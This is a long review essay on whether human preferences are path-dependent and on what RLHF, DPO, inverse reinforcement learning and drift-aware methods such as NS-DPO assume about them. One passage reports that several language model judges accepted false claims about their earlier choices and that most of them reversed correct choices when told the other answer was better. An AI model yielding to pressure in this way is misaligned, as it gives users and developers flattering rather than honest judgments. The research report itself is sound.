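In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice in one session. People repeated their choice 93.3 per cent of the time when the experimenters had handed them the photograph they chose, and 56.6 per cent of the time when the experimenters had secretly handed them the other one instead. A second experiment tested whether looking at the rejected face for longer could explain this. People who were openly given the rejected photograph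 to look at repeated their choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for those whose choice had been secretly swapped. So believing they had chosen a face seems to have made people more likely to choose it later.

The effect on faces did not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had people rate all the faces later the same day and again about 16 days afterwards. On the first day, people rated the face they had originally chosen 0.91 standard deviations above the other if they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 above it if they had explained a swapped one. Among the 25 people who returned, the differences at the second rating were 0.58 and 0.55.

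The effect lasted longer for political opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people at a Swedish university how far they agreed with proposals on health care, education and the environment. A tablet then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they answered again on paper a few minutes later, 73 per cent of the accepted answers were on the opposite side from the original. A week later 41 per cent still were, compared with 12 per cent of answers that the tablet had not changed.

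The 41 per cent figure exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they were less sure of. Counting every altered answer, including those people corrected, about 43 per cent were on the opposite side after a few minutes and 26 per cent after a week. The average shift on the 100-point scale fell from 12.8 points to 4.6. This is still a real effect of the alterations, which were randomly assigned, and Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Among those who accepted a change, the shift was larger if the experimenters had asked them to argue for their supposed view. But a difference that shrinks by almost two thirds in a week may disappear within a month, and the researchers told participants the truth at the second session, so they could not measure the effect later.

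People may also have been trying to repeat what they thought they had said. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a related memory experiment, people who had not noticed that an answer was swapped later misremembered it in the direction of the swap 68 per cent of the time. If Alice wrongly remembers supporting a policy and wants to be consistent, she may say she supports it even though she likes it no more than before.

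Evidence is mixed on whether altering people's survey answers changes how they intend to vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. People noticed at most 22 per cent of the alterations, and some changed how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina.

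A false belief about one's past may last longer than a false belief about one's opinions. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A minority came to believe it, and they ate less egg salad even four months later. However, the people who believed the suggestion were not a random group, and they may have been less fond of egg salad to begin with.

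### Habits and addictions

A single swapped answer is a small push compared with years of doing something. Economists model the effect of repetition with a stock, S, that summarises past consumption:

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + c_t

Here c_t is consumption in month t and δ is the share of the stock that wears off each month. In a model of habit formation, people get satisfaction from how far their consumption exceeds what they are used to, u(c_t − γS_t), where γ is the strength of the habit. If each extra unit is worth steadily less than the one before, and the person buys until the next unit is no longer worth its price, consumption follows the rule

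c_t = a + γS_t,

where a is what they would consume with no habit at all.

Suppose Alice drinks an average of c cups of coffee a day, with a = 1, γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. Her stock next month is then 0.8 times this month's stock plus 1. It settles at 5, when she drinks two and a half cups a day. If a month of free coffee at work raises her stock, a fifth of the excess disappears each month, and 7 per cent remains after a year. Her past affects her coffee drinking for months, but she returns to the same level whatever happened, so this habit is not path-dependent in the long run.

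In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of "rational addiction", in which a person looks ahead and chooses consumption to maximise

Σ β^t [u(c_t, S_t) − p c_t],

where β is the weight given to next month relative to this one and p is the price. The defining assumption is that ∂²u/∂c∂S is positive, meaning that past consumption makes another unit today more valuable. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock also lowers well-being overall. A smoker then gets more out of each cigarette than a non-smoker would, while being worse off for having smoked.

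If this reinforcement is stronger than the rate at which the stock wears off, there can be two stable outcomes. Suppose a smoker ignores the future and smokes c_t = 0.8S_t − 6 cigarettes a day, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 20, and δ is again 0.5. With a stock of exactly 20 he smokes 10 a day, which just replaces what wears off. With a stock of 21 he smokes 10.8, his stock grows to 21.3, and he eventually reaches 20 a day. With a stock of 19 he smokes 9.2, his stock falls to 18.7, and he eventually stops. A brief experience that moves his stock across the threshold of 20 therefore changes where he ends up. Becker and Murphy assume that smokers look ahead, which would move the threshold, but there could still be two outcomes. In their model the function u never changes, consistent with the view of stable tastes that Becker had developed with Stigler, but what the smoker wants today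 depends on his past.

In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested the theory on American cigarette sales and estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent reduced smoking by 4 per cent at first and by 7.5 per cent in the long run. This delay suggests that past smoking affects present smoking, but an ordinary habit with only one stable level would also produce a delayed response. The method can also mistake slow trends in sales for addiction, which is why milk looked more addictive than cigarettes when Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied it to other goods in 2004.

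Randomised experiments on milder habits have found effects that fade. Uri Gneezy and Gary Charness reported in 2009 that students paid to go to the gym eight times in a month kept going more often for weeks after the payments stopped. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy repeated the experiment and found a similar increase, but most of it disappeared after the winter holiday. Habits such as smoking, which are the most likely to have two stable outcomes, are the hardest to test because researchers cannot ethically assign people to take them up.

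### Growing up in different times

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through good and bad periods for the stock market. For each person, they calculated a weighted average of the market's returns in every year since birth. The weight on the return from k years ago was proportional to (age − k)^λ, and they estimated λ from the data. With a λ of about 1.5, typical of their estimates, a return from 30 years ago counts about a quarter as much as last year's for someone aged 50. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the chance of owning shares by about 10 percentage points. People who had experienced low returns also said they were less willing to take financial risks.

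The effect lasts long enough to pass the second half of the test, but birth years were not randomly assigned, and people born at different times differ in much besides the returns they have experienced. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age and survey year, and their comparison is not simply between generations, because the young had experienced better returns than the old in some years and worse in others. People who had experienced low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so some of them may have avoided shares because they expected to lose money rather than because they disliked risk more.

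The division of Germany exposed people to different systems for 40 years. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, even after reunification, former East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They found that the gap was closing and estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations. Sascha Becker and colleagues later showed that the two regions had already differed before the division, so the division may not explain the whole gap. If the estimate is right, growing up in the East left a mark that could last most of a person's remaining life but would eventually fade from the population.

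### Other people's choices

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of social feedback in 2006 with an online music market. More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that saw nothing about other people's choices or to one of eight "worlds" that showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with no downloads. One song, which came 26th when people chose independently, finished first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the popularity of the rest was hard to predict.

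This is strong evidence of path dependence in a market, because the worlds differed only in their visitors and the order of events, but it doesn't show that anyone's taste changed lastingly. Each world's history consisted of different people's downloads, and the researchers did not ask visitors weeks later, with the download counts hidden, which songs they liked. A visitor might have downloaded a popular song out of curiosity and forgotten it the next day. When Salganik and Watts later inverted the popularity rankings, some songs kept their false advantage for a while, but the best songs tended to recover.

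### Which effects last

The best randomised evidence of an effect that outlasts the experimental session concerns political attitudes, but it covers only a week and the effect was shrinking. Studies without random assignment have found differences in attitudes to financial risk and the role of the state that last for decades. Together with what we know about addiction, these findings make lasting path dependence likely in some parts of life, but they don't show that any of the differences would be permanent. The prices people state and their preferences between bets depend heavily on how researchers ask about them, and swapping people's choices between faces leaves no measurable trace after about two weeks. These look like passing effects of context. The evidence that ordinary choices leave a lasting mark on tastes comes largely from the nine participants who returned for a follow-up in Sharot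 and colleagues' study.

No suitable test exists for preferences between AI answers, although one would be cheap to run. Researchers could repeat Wu's experiment and show participants the same pairs again a week and then several months later, before revealing the swaps. Even without a swap, people would not repeat all their choices; in the small three-day retest of chatbot preferences described earlier, they repeated 68 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 68 to 58 per cent, researchers would need about 360 swapped comparisons, compared with Wu's 200, and 360 unswapped ones at each follow-up. They would need more if each person contributed several comparisons.

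## What preference-learning methods assume, and what they learn when the assumptions fail

Even if some preferences depend on a person's history, preference learning does not always rest on a false assumption of ergodicity. Whether a method needs ergodicity depends on what its users do with the result, and most methods also make other assumptions that can fail separately. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats non-ergodicity as the clearest reason why past data may fail to predict future behaviour, but this general argument is too broad when applied to preference learning.

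### Four separate assumptions

Standard preference learning relies on some or all of the following:

- One set of scores can represent everyone, so developers may pool people's choices.
- Preferences stay the same between the time when developers collect the data and the time when the system acts on them.
- Asking people what they prefer does not change what they prefer.
- Using the system does not change what people prefer.

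Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If people have fixed types, pooling people's data fails even though nobody's taste changes. With the seasonal taste, pooling is harmless because everyone agrees, but data from January will be wrong in July.

None of the four assumptions is the same as ergodicity. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 randomly chosen people whether they prefer quiet or lively evenings. If they answer independently, the share who say "quiet" will be close to the ensemble average on that day, whichever of the five models describes their tastes. If two thirds say "quiet" and the developer must make everyone the same suggestion tonight, a quiet evening will suit most people whether or not their tastes are ergodic.

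Ergodicity matters if the developer uses the two-thirds figure to forecast how Alice will divide her evenings over many years. The forecast is right if her type switches monthly, but if her type is fixed, she will either always choose quiet evenings or never choose them.

The figure applies to a later population only if the ensemble average stays constant, which the asymptotic definition of ergodicity does not guarantee. In the model with one absorbing state, for example, a survey taken after one year would understate how many people prefer quiet evenings later. The strict definition rules this out because it requires the ensemble average to be the same every month.

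Even when preferences are strictly ergodic, their average can be a poor guide to what Alice wants tonight. Under monthly switching, guessing "quiet" is right 67 per cent of the time, while guessing that she wants whatever she wanted last month is right 87 per cent of the time. A Pólya urn, by contrast, is non-ergodic, but a long record of one urn predicts its future draws as well as anything could. *Why machines will still not rule the world* warns that simple examples do not generalise to real complex systems, and people may well be less regular than urns. But that concern is about whether the rules of a person's behaviour stay the same, which is a different problem from non-ergodicity.

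### Where each method uses the assumptions

A pooled reward model, the kind most developers use in RLHF, is the function r that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, b_i)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_i is the prompt in comparison i, a_i is the answer the person chose and b_i is the one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as the standard form. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who chose, when they chose, or how the developer put the question, so using this form requires the first three assumptions.

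The developer then trains a policy on these scores. This reuses old scores for new answers, which requires preferences to have stayed the same. Training also relies on the fourth assumption, because neither the scores nor the prompts change in response to what the policy writes.

Fitting a separate reward model to each person avoids pooling preferences across people, but the AI system can still influence how each person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers fit a reward model to Charlie's present preferences and train the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by that model, the chatbot may learn to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

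Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the same expression, with β × log(π/π_ref) in place of r, so it needs the same assumptions. It differs mainly in how developers can respond when preferences change. With RLHF, they can refit the reward model and then train the policy again, but DPO has no separate reward model, so they have to correct the language model itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning can work from one person's behaviour, without pooling data from different people. It still pools that person's choices over time, because it uses the same utility function to calculate the probability of every recorded choice. It therefore assumes that preferences stay fixed both during and after the observation period. Suppose Alice buys a salad every day for 50 days and a burger every day for the next 50. With a fixed utility function, the best fit is that she likes both equally and chooses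 at random.

Inferring preferences from observed behaviour avoids distortion from the wording of questions, although people may behave differently if they know they are being observed. The inference is also a problem when preferences are fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simple explanations, cannot rule out that people systematically act against their own preferences.

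In an assistance game, the machine updates its beliefs about the person's reward parameter, θ, by this rule:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice 1 | θ) × P(choice 2 | θ) × …

The same θ appears in every factor, so old choices count as much as new ones. Suppose the machine's model allows only two possibilities, that Alice prefers salads or that she prefers burgers, and assigns an 80 per cent chance to her picking her favourite each time. She prefers salads for 100 days and then switches permanently to burgers. The machine will take about another 100 days to assign the two possibilities equal probability. Methods that give recent choices more weight can adjust faster.

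The basic assistance game needs other people's data only if the designer uses it to set the starting probabilities, P(θ). The game's last two assumptions merge into one, because the machine asks its questions while it is helping. The machine's actions can change the state of the world but not θ.

| Method | Pools people? | Fixed preferences? | Unaffected by asking? | Unaffected by use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
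| Pooled reward model | Yes | From data collection to use | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | From data collection to use | Yes | Yes |
| IRL from one person | No | Throughout the record and afterwards | Only if it asks questions | Yes |
| Basic assistance game | Only for starting beliefs | Throughout the game | Yes | Yes |

### A population of Pólya urns

Suppose a million people's tastes for quiet or lively evenings have developed like Pólya urns and have now settled. Their long-run shares of quiet evenings are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An app records one choice from each person, and half choose a quiet evening.

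A pooled reward model fitted to these choices gives both kinds of evening the same score. This describes the population correctly, but its predictions of what any one person will choose tonight are right half the time. The equal scores also look like indifference, although a fifth of these people choose the same kind of evening more than 90 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the app has each person's settled share, p. It predicts "quiet" if p is above one half and "lively" otherwise, and is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). This probability is 1/2 when p is 1/2 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Its average over all values of p is 3/4, so the app predicts three quarters of choices correctly, compared with half for the pooled model. The remaining errors come from variation in each person's own choices, which knowing p does not remove.

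*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares a system that must treat everyone alike with one that knows whom it is serving. Let p be the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and let E be the average over people. The first system can pick the answer a person prefers at most max(E[p], 1 − E[p]) of the time. The second achieves E[max(p, 1 − p)], which is never lower. In the paper's example, 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, while mixing the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

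Training on more people would not improve the pooled model, because it has already learned the population average. Its average training penalty would stay at 0.69 per comparison, while a model given each person's share would reach 0.50.

### What individual records can repair

The app does not need to be given p in advance. If it stores one past choice and predicts that the person will repeat it, it is right 67 per cent of the time. If it predicts whichever kind the person has chosen more often, it is right 73 per cent of the time with nine past choices and just under 75 per cent with 100. For this one taste, a short record recovers most of the accuracy lost by pooling.

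The records have to show which choices came from the same person, because 20 choices from each of a million urn-like people have the same overall average as 20 million tosses of a fair coin. When the choices are grouped by person, about 29 per cent of urn-like people would choose quiet at least 15 times out of 20, compared with 2 per cent of people who choose at random.

Barreto and colleagues therefore propose labelling each comparison with an anonymous identifier for the rater. They train a network on everyone's data to find general features of answers, and learn separate weights on those features for each person. For a new user, the system keeps the features and learns only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. Alice's weights come from her own comparisons, although the features are still learned from everyone's.

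Their analysis also shows that with a fixed number of raters, the bound on the model's error for new people eventually stops shrinking, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. To learn the general features, developers therefore want many raters, but to learn Alice's weights, they want several choices from her. If everyone agrees, a model that allows for individual differences may need more data to do as well as one that doesn't.

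We cannot tell from Alice's choices alone, however many we record, whether her past evenings shaped her taste, as in the urn model, or she was born with a fixed probability of choosing each option. Both explanations fit any record of one person's choices equally well.

The two explanations differ on what would have happened if Alice's early experiences had been different. Suppose friends had arranged ten lively evenings for her at the start. Under the urn explanation, she would have had one quiet ball and eleven lively ones, so her expected long-run share of quiet evenings would have been only 1/12, or about 0.08. If her share were fixed, those evenings would not have changed it.

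Experiments on other people could show how much early evenings matter on average. Researchers would randomly give some people ten quiet evenings at the start and others ten lively ones, then compare the groups' long-run preferences. To apply the result to Alice, they would have to assume that her taste develops by the same rule as the participants'. They would then know the range of preferences she might have acquired, but not which one she would have had.

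### What pooling costs the average user

Pooling can lose information even if developers only want to serve people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any permitted policy could provide, divided by the average utility of the policy a method learns, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had. The analysis assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same reliability, β, for everyone.

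The loss arises because a strong preference adds few extra votes. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and choose A 99.3 per cent of the time. The other four fifths value B at 0.1 and A at 0, and choose B 62 per cent of the time. A wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or 50 per cent of comparisons. The answers look equally good, although A provides an average utility of 0.2 and B only 0.08. If there are many answers like B and only one like A, a method that uses one comparison from each person cannot identify A, and will usually provide less than half of the achievable average utility.

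Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in pairwise votes. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. If the policy can move freely away from the starting model, their worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound. If the developer limits how far the policy can move, their distortion can grow exponentially with β.

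The exponential result now looks less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), which shares an author with the original paper, traces it to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model tends to produce. If the two have the same distribution, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the distortion is roughly proportional to β times a measure of the mismatch. Developers can reduce the mismatch by having people compare answers from the model they are about to train.

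*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes a stronger assumption about how people differ and gets a stronger result. It assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the population average. The answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half of its comparisons, so a learner only needs to predict which answer the majority prefers. The method replaces the usual penalty with a count of the comparisons that the model gets wrong. In practice it uses a smooth approximation, because minimising the exact count is computationally hard.

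With enough data, the sign estimator finds the right ranking by average utility. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the error in the direction of the average weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to predict preferences from real people's survey answers. Standard reward learning missed the average direction by 63 degrees and the sign estimator by 41. Disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12 per cent of comparisons to 8 per cent. It is encouraging that the method helped even though these utilities were not exactly symmetric, but the simulated preferences may differ from those of the real people.

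In the paper's own example of a pooling error, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer an option, with a utility of 1, and 30 per cent hate it, with a utility of −10. Its average utility is −2.3, but it wins 51 per cent of comparisons against an alternative worth 0 to everyone, so standard reward learning recommends it. The sign estimator would recommend it too, because it follows the majority and these preferences are far from symmetric.

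Developers can also give different people different mixtures of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that learns from one comparison per person and uses known group memberships, which may overlap. As data accumulate, the method achieves the optimal distortion bound within every named group at once, and the data required grow only logarithmically with the number of groups. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

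Grouping people would not help in the urn example. Everyone started with the same two balls and followed the same rule, so nothing about a person's background predicts where they settled. Group membership helps when it predicts people's tastes, but if chance events in each person's life formed those tastes, the system needs that person's own records.

### When the recorded choices are wrong

Pooling people's answers would be harmless if they shared the same preferences and their answers differed only by chance. Even then, the answers might depend on how the developer asked. Wu's participants rarely noticed when they were shown the answer they had rejected. Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 training comparisons from a public set of conversations, trained reward models on the result, and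 tested them on 8,552 untouched comparisons.

For DeBERTa, a small model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were wrong. For Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs a model ranks correctly, barely fell at first. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped, and was still above 61 per cent with 30 per cent swapped. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

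Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. If 95 per cent of people choose A over B, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 2.9. Swapping 16 per cent of labels at random lowers A's share to 81 per cent and halves the gap to 1.4. Most labels still favour A, so a model that learns the smaller gap ranks the pair correctly. The developer can also partly correct for the smaller gap. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF would change the policy's log-probabilities half as much, and halving the penalty could compensate.

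Errors do more damage when they concentrate on close decisions than when they are random. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa's ranking differed from the clean model's on 40 per cent of test pairs. Swapping 30 per cent at random changed only 20 per cent of rankings. We would expect people's answers to depend most on wording or mood when decisions are close, so real errors may be worse than random ones.

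Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored their picks with the clean model. The benefit of having more answers to choose from shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared when half the labels were wrong. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, but that is no evidence of better answers, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two even when the scores are random.

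These experiments do not show how many labels are wrong in practice. Participants in the human experiment missed 91 per cent of the swaps, but they had made their original choices before the swap, and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded those choices. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, but some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

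AI judges' choices, like people's, depend on how the question is put. Wu told fifteen language models, most from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu described their choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time.

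### Whether the labels express preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people's answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They examined two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these pairs. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, scores for equivalent requests worded differently varied by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases.

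They also took 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given identical content very different scores. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in the task and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. Since they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most practical finding is that inconsistency is related to how people rate, so it doesn't simply average out like random noise. In PluriHarms, less consistent people rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour severe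 raters over careful ones. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

The main reply is that variable answers can still be informative. If someone prefers A to B in 75 per cent of contexts, we can treat this as a weak preference for A, with a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1. The majority of five independent answers would favour A about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 more than 99 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be defensible. The small three-day retest of chatbot comparisons also supports this reply, because people repeated more of their choices than they would have by guessing.

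But the same 75 per cent could also arise if A appeared first in most of the comparisons and the person tends to pick whatever comes first. Showing the answers in random order would remove this effect from the average. More complex statistical models could estimate how reliable each person is, or how much the wording matters, but only if the data contain repeated or reworded questions. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating some questions in later sessions, rewording others and randomising the order. They suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would help, which would cost far less than collecting every label twice.

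## Methods that follow preferences as they change

Averaging a person's answers to a repeated question reduces noise, but only if her preference stays the same. If it changes, her older answers become misleading, and a system that learns from them needs a rule for how quickly to discount them. Slower discounting gives the system more answers to average but makes its estimate more out of date.

### How much of the past to keep

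Suppose Alice's probability of choosing a quiet evening rises steadily from 30 to 70 per cent over 200 evenings. An assistant estimates it with a sliding window, which means that it counts only her most recent choices. A longer window contains more choices, so chance affects the estimate less, but those choices are older on average and the estimate lags further behind. At the end of the 200 evenings, the typical errors in percentage points are:

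| Evenings in the window | Error from lag | Error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 200 | 20 | 3 | 20 |

A window of 50 evenings is close to the best possible here. If her taste changed eight times as fast, the best window would be about a quarter as long, but the assistant does not know in advance how fast her taste changes.

The assistant can discount old choices instead of dropping them, by multiplying the weight of every past choice by a factor γ each evening. With γ = 0.96, a choice loses half its weight in 17 evenings, and the estimate has about the same lag and noise as one from a 50-evening window.

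Both methods are slow to register a sudden change. A change detector can be faster, because it discards the old data as soon as recent choices look too unusual. Suppose Alice has long chosen quiet 30 per cent of the time, and the assistant discards its old data whenever she chooses quiet five evenings in a row. If her probability jumps to 70 per cent, the assistant will detect the change after 16 or 17 evenings on average. If nothing changes, it will raise a false alarm about once every 590 evenings. Requiring only three quiet evenings in a row would cut the delay to about six evenings but cause a false alarm about once every 50 evenings.

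The assistant can also treat Alice's preference as a hidden state that may change, and infer the state from her choices. In the assistance game described earlier, a machine that had observed Alice preferring salads for 100 days took about 100 more to assign burgers an equal probability of being her favourite. If the machine instead assumes a 1 per cent chance each day that her favourite has switched, it assigns salads a probability of at most 99.7 per cent even after a long run of them. Three burgers in a row are then enough to make burgers slightly more probable. But the machine will sometimes be wrong for a few days when she eats three burgers in a row by chance.

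Hidden-state models can also handle preferences that recur, such as the seasonal taste described earlier. An assistant that relies on last month's choices will be wrong every May and September, while one that includes the month in the state can use last year's choices.

### Non-stationary direct preference optimization

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied discounting to DPO. They first released their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, in July 2024. It minimises

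−Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(β log[π(a_i)/π_ref(a_i)] − β log[π(b_i)/π_ref(b_i)]),

where t_i is the time step at which someone preferred answer a_i to answer b_i, and T is the present. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.95, a comparison made 20 steps before the latest one counts 36 per cent as much, and one made 50 steps before it counts 8 per cent as much.

The theoretical analysis covers policies that score answers by a weighted sum of d fixed features. The weights that fit people's preferences, θ_t, may change gradually or all at once, but the changes must add up to no more than a known drift budget B:

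‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_{T−1}‖ ≤ B.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights is then no more than a small regularisation term plus

C₁ √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) + C₂ B √(d/n) / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2)),

where n is the number of comparisons and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n, B or γ. The part with C₁ is the learning error, which comes from having limited data. The part with C₂ is the tracking error, which comes from drift and grows as γ approaches 1, because the method then relies more on old data. The cost of a low γ appears when Son and colleagues convert this into a bound on lost reward, which has an extra factor of roughly √(T(1 − γ)).

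Setting γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)) balances these effects. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on lost reward is then proportional to d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many in standard results for unchanging preferences.

This guarantee weakens as data accumulate if preferences drift and comparisons arrive at steady rates, because B and n then both grow in proportion to time. It is most informative about preferences that change for a while and then settle. A developer would also usually have to guess B.

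In a synthetic test, the researchers generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, moved to new values over the next 33, and then stayed there. For any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of preferences correctly at step 101, while ordinary DPO did worst of the methods tested. A sliding window of 33 steps, which contained only data from the final stable period, did about as well but needed more training.

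Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a 2023 chat model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with simulated drift. In one, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. In the other two datasets, the labels could switch abruptly from one automated scorer's judgments to another's. NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most labels, but it had little or no advantage when the scorers disagreed less.

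Nobody changed their mind in any of these datasets. For one dataset, the researchers also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

NS-DPO still learns one set of preferences for everyone, so it can follow only changes that people share. Under the monthly-switching model, individual tastes keep changing while the proportion who prefer quiet stays at two thirds. Old and new comparisons are then equally good evidence about the average, so discounting the old ones only wastes data.

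### Updating a model for one person

A system needs feedback from a person to follow that person's preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a small reward model that picks one of several candidate answers and learns from the user's rating of it. The method tracks how certain its predictions are for different features of answers. If a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error, the method lowers its confidence only in the features of that answer. It then tries more varied answers until its predictions improve. The reasoning is that someone who starts to want longer answers has probably not stopped caring about accuracy, so a system should not have to relearn both.

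The researchers tested this on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, by reversing the ratings of half the users after initial training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers their method picked had an average rating of 0.641. A model that kept learning but never experimented reached 0.601, the best sliding window 0.560, and a model that stopped learning 0.541, no better than picking at random. When no ratings changed, the method scored 0.681 and the model that never experimented scored 0.684, so preparing for change barely lowered the average rating.

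These gains are useful but modest, since always picking the best answer would have scored 0.875. The test is also a poor match for the argument for selective forgetting. Reversing someone's ratings changes their whole taste, whereas the method is meant for people who change in some respects and stay the same in others.

Retraining the language model itself can damage what it has learned about preferences that have not changed. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on one goal and then another. Training for harmlessness after helpfulness reduced the score margin for helpfulness by 69 per cent. In the opposite order, the margin for harmlessness fell by 24 per cent.

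### Whether language models notice a change

A chatbot can also follow someone's preferences without retraining, by reading its earlier conversations with them. The method in *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) gives less attention to older turns of a conversation but keeps the opening instructions at full weight. In one mode, it discounts older turns more steeply when the user's new message resembles an earlier one, because corrections often reuse the words they correct. But people also reuse their words when they repeat a preference they still hold.

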